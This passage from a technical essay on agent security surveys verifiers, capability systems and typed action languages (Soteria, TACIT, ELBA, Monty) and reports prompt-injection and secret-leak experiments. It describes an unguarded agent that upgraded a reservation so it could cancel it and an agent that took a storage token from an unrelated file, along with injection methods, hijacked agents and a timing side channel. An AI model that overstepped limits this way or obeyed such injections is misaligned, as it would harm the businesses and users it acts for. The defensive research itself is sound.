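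Mistakes in the rules can also let calls through. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation. If a `forbid` rule looks up missing information, Cedar skips it, and the forbidden call may go through. AWS therefore checks every generated rule against a description of the available tools, which prevents many such errors.

However, a solver cannot determine whether the administrator wanted a limit of €1,000 or €10,000. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that also turns an agent's instructions into Cedar rules. The system uses a second language model to judge whether the rules match the intended meaning, but that judgement has none of the certainty of the solver's answers.

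### Soteria, a checked language for plans

A restricted language can also be the action language itself. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system in which a language model writes a plan and software checks it before any tool runs. A plan consists of named states. Each state performs at most one action per branch, such as a tool call, and then moves to another state. This simplified version of an example from the paper cancels an airline reservation:

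```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)              go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)   go to CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                      go to DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                         go to NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)          go to DONE
```

Soteria rejects any plan whose states form a cycle, according to the paper's appendix. A plan can repeat a call for each element of a list, but it cannot return to an earlier state. Like a program in the invoice language, it therefore finishes if every call returns.

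The restriction also makes verification simpler. The verifier can go through the states in order and carry forward every fact it has established about the plan's variables. If plans had cycles, it would also need an *invariant*, a statement that stays true through every round of the loop, and finding a suitable one is often the hard part of proving a program correct.

Soteria verifies three properties:

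- **Tool contracts.** Each tool has a contract, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. Every call in the plan must meet its tool's requirements.
- **Progress.** Every state must be reachable, and the plan must never arrive at a state that it cannot leave, unless that state is an intended end.
- **Policy compliance.** Every possible path through the plan must obey the organisation's rules.

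The cancellation plan fails the last of these checks. The airline's policy requires the agent to confirm that the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip. To test this, the verifier adds an imaginary log of tool calls to the plan. At the end of every path, each cancellation in the log must come after a flight check for the same reservation that returned the right result. One path cancels without such a check, so Soteria rejects the plan and asks the model to repair it.

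### How much the verified plans contributed

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 requests to an airline, 114 to a retailer, and 43 longer jobs involving files, documents and terminals. They used four models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With Soteria, none of the models broke a rule in any test, though they did not always accomplish the task. None of the comparison systems, which included other monitors and a language model acting as judge, prevented rule-breaking in more than 93% of the tasks in any one test.

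The researchers then built the system up in stages on the airline tasks. "Conformance" in the table is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and "success" is the share in which it also did what the customer wanted. Sub-plans are verified procedures, such as a standard cancellation, that a larger plan can reuse.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
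|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With verification and sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With a monitor on every tool call as well | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verification and sub-plans together raised conformance by only six and four percentage points, and the monitor accounted for the rest of the increase. Verification and sub-plans probably added so little mainly because, by default, Soteria gives the plan to a second language model as a checklist instead of executing it as a program. That model makes the calls and may depart from the plan. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, so faulty plans alone are unlikely to explain violations in a fifth of the tasks.

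Soteria also has a strict mode, which accepts only fully verified plans and blocks every call that the plan does not allow at that point. The plan then limits the agent's actions directly, but the agent is less flexible. If a customer who is cancelling one reservation also asks about another, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup that the default mode would allow.

The perfect conformance score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured conformance with the same formal rules that the monitor enforces by blocking calls. They wrote 98 of these rules with help from a language model, and they corrected some and added missing ones while auditing the results.

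An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class because the airline allows business-class passengers to cancel, and then cancelled it. The formal rule might still leave a gap, because it only requires an earlier lookup that shows business class (or one of three other grounds for cancelling). An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and checked the flights would seem to comply.

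The success rates are better evidence that the plans help. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 88% of the airline tasks with Soteria and in 56% with the best alternative. The benefit was less certain for GPT-5.4-mini. Over five runs with fewer attempts at planning, it averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, a monitor that uses no plan, and the margins of error overlapped. Without any safeguard, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the file and document tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed fewer tasks overall, 18.6%, but all of them within the rules.

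A verifier that checks a plan in advance can enforce rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. It rejects any plan in which some path ends without the required step. Schneider's result shows that a monitor that only blocks calls cannot enforce such rules.

All of this depends on accurate tool contracts, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a contract for Railway's `volumeDelete` listed the volume as deleted but not the backups stored inside it. A plan that deletes a volume and then restores it from those backups could pass every check. Soteria compares each tool's result with its contract and stops if they differ, but by then the call has taken effect.

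### Why Dhall's creator advertises totality

Dhall's creator, Gabriella Gonzalez, gives two reasons on Haskell for All for advertising totality even though it does not make programs fast. The first is that achieving totality requires getting several other things right. Dhall had to exclude general recursion, close every loophole in its type system, and forbid arbitrary side effects. People who care about security want these features anyway, so "not Turing-complete" can serve as shorthand for them.

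Side effects belong on the list because they can bring recursion back. Suppose a language without recursion lets programs store a function in a variable and replace it later. A programmer can write a function that calls whatever the variable contains, then store that same function in the variable. Once called, the function calls itself forever.

Gonzalez's other reason is social. Programmers who say that configuration files should not be Turing-complete usually mean that the files should not have arbitrary side effects, hide their meaning behind layers of indirection, or crash. Gonzalez agrees that none of these goals requires giving up Turing-completeness. But the phrase has come to signal those priorities, so using it tells these programmers that Dhall was designed with them in mind.

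The shorthand works poorly for action languages. A configuration file only has to produce a value, so Dhall could do without arbitrary effects. An action language exists to cause effects, and its designers can guarantee termination while keeping a command that deletes every invoice. The language would then be total but lack the restriction on Gonzalez's list that matters most for preventing damage.

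A 2024 post by Alex Kladov, the programmer behind matklad, is in effect a reply to Gonzalez, though it mentions neither Gonzalez nor Dhall. Kladov argues that people never want the absence of Turing-completeness for its own sake, and that the properties they do want are mostly independent of it. He says a good configuration language should be deterministic, so that the same file always gives the same result. Python isn't, because the expression `id([])` can return a different number each time Python starts. The language should also be defined precisely enough for every implementation to agree, and its results should not depend on outside files or settings. It should give attackers no access to secrets, and if overload is a concern, it needs a real limit on running time.

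Most of these properties also make sense for an action language, and designers can pursue each one separately. Independence from the outside world is the exception, because an agent that pays invoices, for example, has to read them first. Keeping secrets from attackers then depends on which files and services the commands can reach.

The last property Kladov considers is simplicity. He thinks a ban on recursion and unbounded loops might make programs simpler, but he is not sure. Programmers can get around the ban with roundabout code, but the extra effort may lead them to look for a simpler solution. A language model can write roundabout code with little effort, so the ban may do less to simplify the programs that agents write.

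## What happens when an agent may compute freely but holds few capabilities?

Cedar and Soteria restrict what people or models can write so that software can check it. Capability security, an older approach, restricts what a program can reach but not what it can compute. If a program can reach nothing outside itself, the worst it can do is waste time and memory, even if it is written in a Turing-complete language. Useful agents need some access, so designers have to grant it in small pieces that they can control.

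### Access that a program has to receive

Widely used operating systems mostly decide what a program may do based on who started it. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use the card game Solitaire as an example. It only needs to draw in its own window, respond to clicks and perhaps save a game, but it runs with all of the user's access. It could therefore search the user's email and sell what it finds without breaking any of the system's rules.

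Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described an alternative in 1966. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability systems, they introduced the word "capability". In their design, the operating system keeps a list for each running computation. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as read or write. The program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it can't name an object that isn't on the list.

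A capability is thus an unforgeable reference that lets its holder perform particular operations on a particular resource. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The shell commands `cp a b` and `cat < a > b` both copy file `a` to file `b`. `cp` receives the two names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In the second command, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` could do its job with no other access, although today's systems let it open the user's other files anyway.

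Mark Miller's dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), develops the idea into the *object-capability model*. A program consists of objects that hold references to one another and interact only by sending messages along those references. Suppose an object called Bob has a reference to another called Carol. Bob can have obtained it in only four ways:

- Bob had it when the system started.
- Bob created Carol.
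- Bob's creator had it and built it into Bob.
- Alice, who had references to both, sent Bob a message containing it.

Miller's summary is "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references leads from an agent's program to the payroll database, the program can't reach it, however long it computes. It also can't turn text into a reference. Railway's token, by contrast, was text, so the PocketOS agent gained control of the company's storage by reading a file.

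The same rule covers new code entering a running system, such as a program a model has just written. Miller describes a *loader*, which takes the code and a set of references and starts a program that holds only those references. Alice can then run code she doesn't understand. Java's standard loader fails this requirement because any code can use certain powerful system classes by name, whether or not Alice granted them. Ordinary Python fails it too, since every program can import a module that can delete files.

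### Permission and authority

Counting a program's capabilities may understate what it can do. Miller calls direct access to an object *permission*, and uses *authority* for everything a program can bring about, including through other programs. In Miller's example, Alice may write to a system's password file and Bob may not. But Bob can send messages to Alice, who writes whatever he requests. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file without having permission. Similarly, an invoice assistant that has only `send_email` has the authority to make payments if another program pays every invoice that arrives by email.

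Intermediate programs can also reduce authority. Suppose the company gives its assistant `limited_pay` instead of `pay`:

```
allowed = true

limited_pay(payee, amount):
    if allowed:
        pay(payee, amount)
```

The company keeps control of `allowed`. If it sets `allowed` to false, the assistant still holds `limited_pay`, but calling it no longer moves any money. Miller traces this pattern, the *caretaker*, to work by Redell in 1974. Some researchers still argued later that capability systems could not withdraw access once it was granted. Miller answers that they looked only at permissions. The assistant never had permission to call `pay`, and it keeps its permission to call `limited_pay`, so its permissions are the same before and after, but it loses the authority to move money.

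Nobody can calculate exactly how much authority a program will eventually have in every system, because that depends on how all the other programs behave, but the references set a safe upper limit. If no path of references connects the assistant to the payroll, the assistant can't affect it through the system's ordinary operations. If there is a path, it might, and an analyst can learn more by examining programs along the way, such as the caretaker. Miller complains that people often misread the undecidability theorem of Harrison and colleagues as ruling out such analysis, when it shows only that designers can choose rules that make the question undecidable. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and these limits.

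### Programs that start with no access

WebAssembly, a code format that browsers and many servers can run, follows this principle. It has loops and a working memory, so a program can carry out any computation that fits in that memory. But it has no instruction for opening a file or contacting a server. A program can do these things only by calling functions that the host (the software that loads it) has supplied.

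Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python made by the software company Pydantic, applies the same principle to code written by AI models. It comes close to the harmless Python imagined earlier. Pydantic's *Monty* gives the example of a model working out how long a bar of chocolate could power a light bulb. The model writes a program that calls `nutrition('chocolate bar')`, receives 230 kilocalories, and calculates that a 10-watt bulb would run for 26.7 hours. The function `nutrition` runs on the host, and the program receives only its result. The program cannot access files, environment variables or the network unless the developer provides a way to do so.

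Monty does not require programs to terminate. The documentation of the interpreter's core, Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, includes a recursive function and the endless loop `while True: pass`, which Monty stops after 20 milliseconds. Monty can also refuse excessive memory requests, so an attempt to build a string of a trillion characters fails before the interpreter sets aside any space for it. This protection has to come from metering because a program needs no capability to keep a processor busy.

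Whenever a program calls a host function, Monty can pause and pass the function's name and arguments to the developer's software, which performs the operation and resumes the program with the result. The software can also save a paused session and continue it days later, after a person has approved the call. It therefore receives each call separately and can refuse any of them. A host function like `run(text)` would undo most of this protection.

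The guarantee also depends on the interpreter having no exploitable bugs. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that Monty's isolation comes from the interpreter itself, with no container or virtual machine around it. Pydantic has offered rewards to anyone who can break out. It paid in the first round, but nobody escaped in the second, according to its *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. The programmer Simon Willison added another layer by running Monty inside WebAssembly (*Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, 2026).

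### Secrets that a program can use but not reveal

Withholding access works less well when an agent needs two capabilities that are dangerous together. Suppose an agent has to summarise confidential contracts, and the model behind it runs on another company's servers. A sandbox has to let the agent both read the contracts and contact the model. Text from the contracts leaks when the agent includes it in a message to the model.

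*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system built to prevent such leaks. The agent writes its actions in Scala 3, a general-purpose language with loops and recursion, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. The researchers assume that an attacker may fully control the agent's model.

The compiler records in a function's type which capabilities the function may use. If `f` is a capability for a file, two small functions have these types:

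```
(s: String) => f.write(s)        String ->{f} Unit
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase     String -> String
```

The first function takes text, writes it to the file and returns `Unit`, Scala's type for no useful value. The `{f}` in its type shows that it may use the file. The second function converts text to uppercase. Its plain arrow means that it uses no capabilities, so it is pure.

When a program reads a file that the user has marked as classified, it does not receive ordinary text. The text comes inside a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent's code cannot open. The code can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` operation, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result again. `map` accepts only pure functions:

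```
secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)         accepted
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })     rejected
```

The compiler rejects the second line before anything runs. This check also blocks leaks that a monitor watching one run at a time would miss, such as the earlier email whose greeting reveals whether the company is solvent. If the company's accounts are in a `Classified` wrapper, the agent can compute the greeting from them, but the result stays in the wrapper and `send_email` will not accept it.

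The agent can still do useful work with the contents. It can send a wrapped contract to a second language model, which runs locally and is trusted by the user, and receive a wrapped summary. If the program prints that summary, the user sees the text on a separate channel, while the agent's own model sees only `Classified(****)`. Errors could also leak information about a secret, since a function could deliberately divide by zero whenever the secret starts with "A". TACIT turns such errors into ordinary failure values, which can also stay in the wrapper.

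A pure function can still leak a secret through its running time. For example, it can calculate for a second if the first bit of the secret is 1 and return immediately if it is 0. Anyone who times the call learns that bit, and 128 such calls, one for each bit, would reveal a 128-bit key. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee, as Miller did. Guaranteed termination would not prevent the leak, because the function finishes in both cases. A stricter limit on computation could prevent it if every call to `map` had a fixed time budget and always took exactly that long, because the call's duration would then reveal nothing.

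### File access that expires

TACIT also limits how long a program keeps a capability. This program receives access to one folder for the duration of a block:

```
requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
    fs.access("report.txt").read()
}
```

The block returns the text of the report, and the capability `fs` then stops working. A program might try to keep its access by returning a function that reads another file later:

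```
requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
    () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
```

This function uses `fs`, so its type has to mention `fs`. But `fs` has no meaning outside the block, so the type of the block's result can't mention it, and the compiler rejects the program. The compiler can't always determine which file a program will name, so TACIT checks at runtime that each path lies inside `/data`. Requesting a folder also requires its own capability, which stops a program from opening files inside `map`.

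Programs similarly request network access and external commands by listing the servers or commands they need. TACIT's types do not cover what an external command does once it starts. If the list of permitted commands includes a shell, the agent again has `run(text)`. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands, such as `git diff`, which displays changes to files, and adding a sandbox when security is critical.

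### The properties the language needs

TACIT's guarantees rest on three properties of the language in which the agent writes:

- **Capability safety.** A program can't forge a capability or hide the fact that it uses one.
- **Capability completeness.** Every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, apart from effects that the system can contain during the run, such as errors.
- **Local purity.** Types can state that a particular part of a program uses only certain capabilities, or none.

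None of these properties concerns termination or position in the Chomsky hierarchy. Standard Scala lacks the first property because some of its features let a program give the compiler the wrong type for a value. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a *safe mode* that bans those features. Safe mode restricts how programmers can write a program but leaves Scala Turing-complete.

Some library code needs the banned features for harmless purposes, such as storing earlier results to save time. A programmer can mark this code as safe, and the compiler does not verify the claim. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and a mistake there could break the guarantee for every agent that uses it. eBPF's helpers have the same weakness, although TACIT's trusted code is much smaller than the Linux kernel.

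An earlier system, CaMeL, restricts computation. It tracks the origin of each value while a program runs, and its version of Python does not let agents define functions or use recursion. Odersky and colleagues argue that lifting this ban and checking each part of a program in advance would require a precise analysis of how data flows through functions, which can take exponential time. In TACIT, each function's type lists the capabilities the function uses, so the compiler can check the parts of a program separately.

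### The same language with and without the wrapper

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets, including confidential documents and passwords for online services. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, each went through 131 trials. In 120 of them, the researchers paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent will read. Some injections were disguised as system messages, and others contained Scala code for reading the secret files. In the other 11 trials, a malicious user asked for secrets, directly in five and under a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency, in six.

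Each model ran every trial twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` wrappers and once with them as ordinary text. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | With wrapper | Without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 with a malicious user | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
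| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 with a malicious user | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet revealed secrets to two of the 11 malicious users and MiniMax to eight. Three injections also succeeded against MiniMax.

This experiment directly tests whether hazard can change while computing power stays the same. Its two halves differed only in what programs could do with the secrets. Both used the same models, tasks, attacks and language, and the wrapper doesn't limit calculation, because `map` accepts any pure function.

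The number of leaks is small, however. If the wrapper made no difference, each leak would be equally likely to occur in either half. Sonnet's two leaks would then both fall in the unwrapped half one time in four, so its result alone proves little. For MiniMax's 11 leaks, the chance is one in 2,048. The type system is also designed to guarantee perfect scores, so the trials mainly test whether these agents would happen upon flaws in the implementation, and a patient attacker might find flaws that they missed.

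The experiment also measured only one kind of harm, printing a secret, so an agent that deleted the whole project without printing one would have counted as secure. No group of agents used a weaker language, so the results can't show whether restricting computation would also have helped.

The wrapper did not stop the agents from completing legitimate tasks. On the 120 trials with such tasks, Sonnet succeeded in 99.2% with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax succeeded in 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's 83.3% is partly an artefact, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

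### Results on public benchmarks

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections, using its standard tasks in banking, office work, Slack (a workplace chat service) and travel. Each of two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, faced 963 attacks. Only one attack counted as successful. In that case, an instruction hidden in hotel reviews recommended a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark recorded a success for the attacker because the answer contained the other hotel's name.

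The researchers describe TACIT's task completion rate as comparable to CaMeL's, but the two rates sometimes differed widely. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

Agents performed about as well writing typed Scala as they did making ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala in both settings. Odersky and colleagues credit the clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages. At most 8% of the generated programs in any setting failed to compile and needed another attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems.

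### A return type as a safeguard

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a similar design in Haskell, where a program's type shows whether it can have effects. In the paper's system, ELBA, a developer calls an agent like any other function and states the type of result it must return. The model writes a Haskell program, and ELBA runs the program only if it has that type.

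Their simplest example is a calculator whose agent must return an `Int`, a whole number. Suppose a user asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. The model might write:

```
do system "rm -rf /"
   return (factorial 5)
```

In Haskell, any program that calls `system` has a type marked `IO`, for input and output. This program therefore has type `IO Int`, not `Int`, and ELBA rejects it. The model can still use recursion and any other pure computation to find the factorial. (Haskell has a few functions that evade this rule, but a standard setting called Safe Haskell excludes them.)

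A program can pass the type check and still run forever. The expression `length [1..]` has type `Int`, so it passes, but it never finishes because the list is endless. Zhou and colleagues suggest that richer types could one day guarantee termination and limit resource use. Until then, a public calculator of this kind needs a time limit like Monty's.

Most agents need some effects. Zhou and colleagues' main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies, under the rule that every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. With unrestricted Python, the agent could write an invented entry straight to the file. A single tool that fetches an entry and saves it would prevent this, but then the agent could not use code to sort the entries or choose the earliest. ELBA gives the agent three functions instead:

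- `dblpSearch` finds papers and returns their identifiers.
- `dblpFetchBib` returns the entry for one paper, with the type `Trusted Bib`.
- `appendToBibFile` adds an entry to the file, and accepts only a `Trusted Bib`.

The library hides the operation that creates `Trusted` values, so the agent's code can get one only from DBLP. The agent must also return a program of type `BibIO`, an effect type that the developer defined for these functions. Haskell's ordinary command for writing files has type `IO`, so the compiler rejects it in a `BibIO` program. Within these limits, the agent can use any code to compare, filter and sort entries. As with TACIT, the guarantee depends on the library being correct. If `dblpFetchBib` fetched its data from the wrong website, the compiler would still accept the result as trusted.

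In a test with Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 topics, none of the 925 citations from ELBA had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The comparison does not isolate the effect of types, because the ordinary agent wrote its citations from search results and memory, whereas ELBA copied them from DBLP.

### Agents that call other agents

An ELBA program can call an agent, for example to read a search result and decide what to do next. The new agent must return a type that fits the surrounding program, so it can't have effects that its parent lacks. The parent can also give it fewer effects, for instance by requesting an `Int`.

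Zhou and colleagues prove that whatever Haskell's type system guarantees about the traces of ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof makes no assumption about what the model writes. It replaces each call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the type of its answer and runs the answer if it passes. The result is an ordinary program with the same traces, so the usual guarantee applies. Agents may call further agents, but only to a fixed depth, and the proof works upwards from the lowest level.

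They then tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which hidden instructions are meant to make an agent misuse a company's chat system. For these tasks, ELBA used LIO, an existing Haskell library that labels each computation with the sources that may have influenced it and checks those labels as the program runs. Once a program reads a page from an untrusted website, for example, LIO blocks it from sending messages that require a more trusted source.

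All four models resisted all of the benchmark's standard attacks, even without LIO's rules. To make the test harder, the researchers assumed that every injection takes over the agent that reads it, so they replaced that agent's instructions with the attacker's text. Each model went through 735 such trials with the rules and 735 without them, in the same language.

| Model | Attacks resisted with rules | Attacks resisted without rules | Tasks completed with rules | Tasks completed without rules |
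|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The perfect scores include 29 trials that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks. Zhou and colleagues reviewed each one and found that the agent had only visited a harmless web page.

Like the TACIT experiment, this test changes what programs may do and keeps the language fixed. It has more trials and covers unwanted actions as well as leaks. The rules also reduced task completion more than in the TACIT experiment. Agents completed 40% to 48% of their legitimate tasks with the rules and 67% to 76% without them, because the rules also blocked harmless actions that followed contact with untrusted data. Agents completed even fewer tasks under CaMeL's rules. When there was no attack, they completed four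 to six of the 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, compared with eight to ten under ELBA's rules. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its agents call the model again after reading new data, whereas CaMeL's write one program at the start.

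## How should designers choose and limit the commands they expose?

The experiments with TACIT and ELBA changed what programs could do with particular commands while the language stayed the same. Designers have to make that kind of decision for every command, and a shorter list isn't always safer. Suppose the invoice company replaces `pay(payee, amount)` with twelve commands, one for each regular supplier, such as `pay_ash(amount)` and `pay_birch(amount)`. The language now has more commands, but its programs can pay only those twelve suppliers.

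*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege not just to the number of tools but to which tools an agent sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments it may use, how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent receives. Designers can't leave these choices to the model. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that in a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

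### The confused deputy

In the late 1970s, a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, overwrote the company's billing records. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with some details changed. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer entered the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it replace the billing information with debugging output.

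The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its special permission for SYSX, but it had no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy uses the term *confused deputy* for a program that someone leads into misusing authority it holds legitimately.

The obvious fixes did not work well. If the compiler refused to write to any file in SYSX, it would block customers who had a legitimate reason to write there. If it protected only the billing file, other sensitive files would remain exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

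Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. The customer passes the compiler a reference to the output file, and the compiler holds a separate reference to the statistics file. A customer who has no access to the billing file has no reference to it to pass. The `cat` command in the previous section received its files the same way.

An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy, because it acts with its owner's authority while reading text from strangers. For example, a fraudulent invoice might contain an instruction for the agent to pay Mallory. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent receives, but by default they do not check whether each call, with its actual arguments, is authorised.

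Capabilities would solve part of this problem. If `pay` accepted only references to approved suppliers, an invoice could not create a reference to Mallory just by including the name. But the assistant would still hold references to all the approved suppliers, and a misleading invoice could make it choose the wrong one. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) therefore relates protection from confused deputies to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted operations.

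### Two acceptable commands, one leak

Commands that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a malicious tool that tried to steal an SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers. Without restrictions, the tool read the key and sent it over the network. When the researchers blocked the network, the tool could still read the key but not send it. When they also blocked access to the file, it couldn't read the key.

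A designer who scored file access and network access separately and added the scores would miss this leak.

Checking every pair of operations by hand soon becomes impractical. Gmail offers programs 79 operations, which form 79 × 78 / 2 = 3,081 pairs. Designers can more easily label the operations that read private data and those that send data out, then write rules for the two groups. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes explicit bans on certain combinations, and *Bounded Agents* also restricts combined actions.

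A complete ban on reading files and using the network would break many useful tools. Bühler and colleagues generated a list of the access needed by each of 296 popular tool programs. According to these lists, 74.1% read files and 83.1% contact other computers, so at least 57.2% do both. A narrower rule might let a tool read one folder and contact one website. TACIT instead allows both operations but keeps secrets in a wrapper.

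Splitting the commands between agents doesn't necessarily help. If one agent reads contracts and passes summaries to another that sends email, together they can leak information that neither could leak alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by different agents in a company combine. Read-only access to a database can also allow leaks, even though it prevents changes.

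### A loss limit for the invoice assistant

With the original `pay`, one call can empty the company's €5 million account. Suppose the company replaces it with this command:

```
limited_pay(payee, amount):
    if payee is approved
       and 0 < amount <= 500
       and count_today < 20:
        count_today = count_today + 1
        pay(payee, amount)
```

At most 20 calls a day pass the test, and each moves at most €500, so the direct loss is at most €10,000 a day. This limit holds whatever program makes the calls. Even if the agent writes Python with endless loops and an attacker completely controls the model, emptying the account would take at least 500 days.

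As in the earlier examples, limiting only the size or only the number of payments would not protect the account. The list of approved payees doesn't affect the calculation, but it prevents payments to strangers and may make money sent by mistake easier to recover.

The limit holds only under several conditions:

- **No other route to the money.** The PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file, and a bank token would let the assistant bypass `limited_pay` in the same way.
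- **No control over the rules.** The assistant must not be able to change the limits or reset the count.
- **One shared count.** If ten agents each have their own count, the limit becomes €100,000.
- **No gap between the check and the count.** Otherwise two simultaneous calls could both read a count of 19 and both make a payment.

If the daily count resets at midnight, an attacker can make 20 payments just before and 20 just after, moving €20,000 within minutes. Counting the payments in the previous 24 hours avoids this. The command also raises the count before it pays, so a payment still counts even if the bank's response never arrives.

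These limits make the assistant less useful. It needs five days to pay 90 invoices, and it can't pay Ash Ltd's €1,200 invoice in one payment. It would have to split the bill into three payments or ask a person to approve the full amount. A fixed list of payees also blocks new suppliers. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested such a list on banking tasks with Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model completed 100% of ordinary tasks without the list but 80% with it, because the list blocked one legitimate first payment. The test was small, and the list had no measurable effect on attack success because none of the 40 attacks had succeeded without it.

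### Losses outside the limit

The €10,000 limit covers only money that leaves through `limited_pay`. The assistant can still use `send_email` to reveal customers' bank details. An email might also persuade an employee to transfer a much larger sum by hand.

Even within the payment limit, the assistant may pay the wrong approved supplier. If Birch Ltd receives the money for Ash Ltd's invoice, Ash Ltd may charge a late fee or stop delivering. Someone can also redirect payments by changing the bank details behind an approved name, without changing the list of names.

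An attacker can use the limit against the company. Twenty one-cent payments use up the day's allowance, so the assistant can't pay real invoices until the next day.

### Does undecidability make risk impossible to quantify?

*Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025), a survey of agent security research by Shi, Du and colleagues, argues that an agent with memory and tools can carry out any computation, so nobody can always predict whether it will take a sensitive action. The survey concludes that this "renders risk pre-quantification impossible".

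The proof applies the earlier argument for Rice's theorem to an agent that simulates a Turing machine M and deletes the whole file system if M halts. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent is safe would solve the halting problem.

The proof is sound for an idealised agent with unlimited memory that follows its instructions exactly, but the conclusion about risk does not follow. Suppose the agent calls `limited_pay` when M halts, instead of deleting files. It may be impossible to tell whether the agent will ever make a payment, but the direct loss can't exceed €10,000 a day either way, so nobody has to predict what it will do.

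The same reply applies to the original example. The survey defines a safe agent as one that never *generates* a forbidden sequence of actions. If the server refuses every deletion, the files stay intact even if the agent is unsafe by that definition, so designers don't need to predict whether it will request a deletion.

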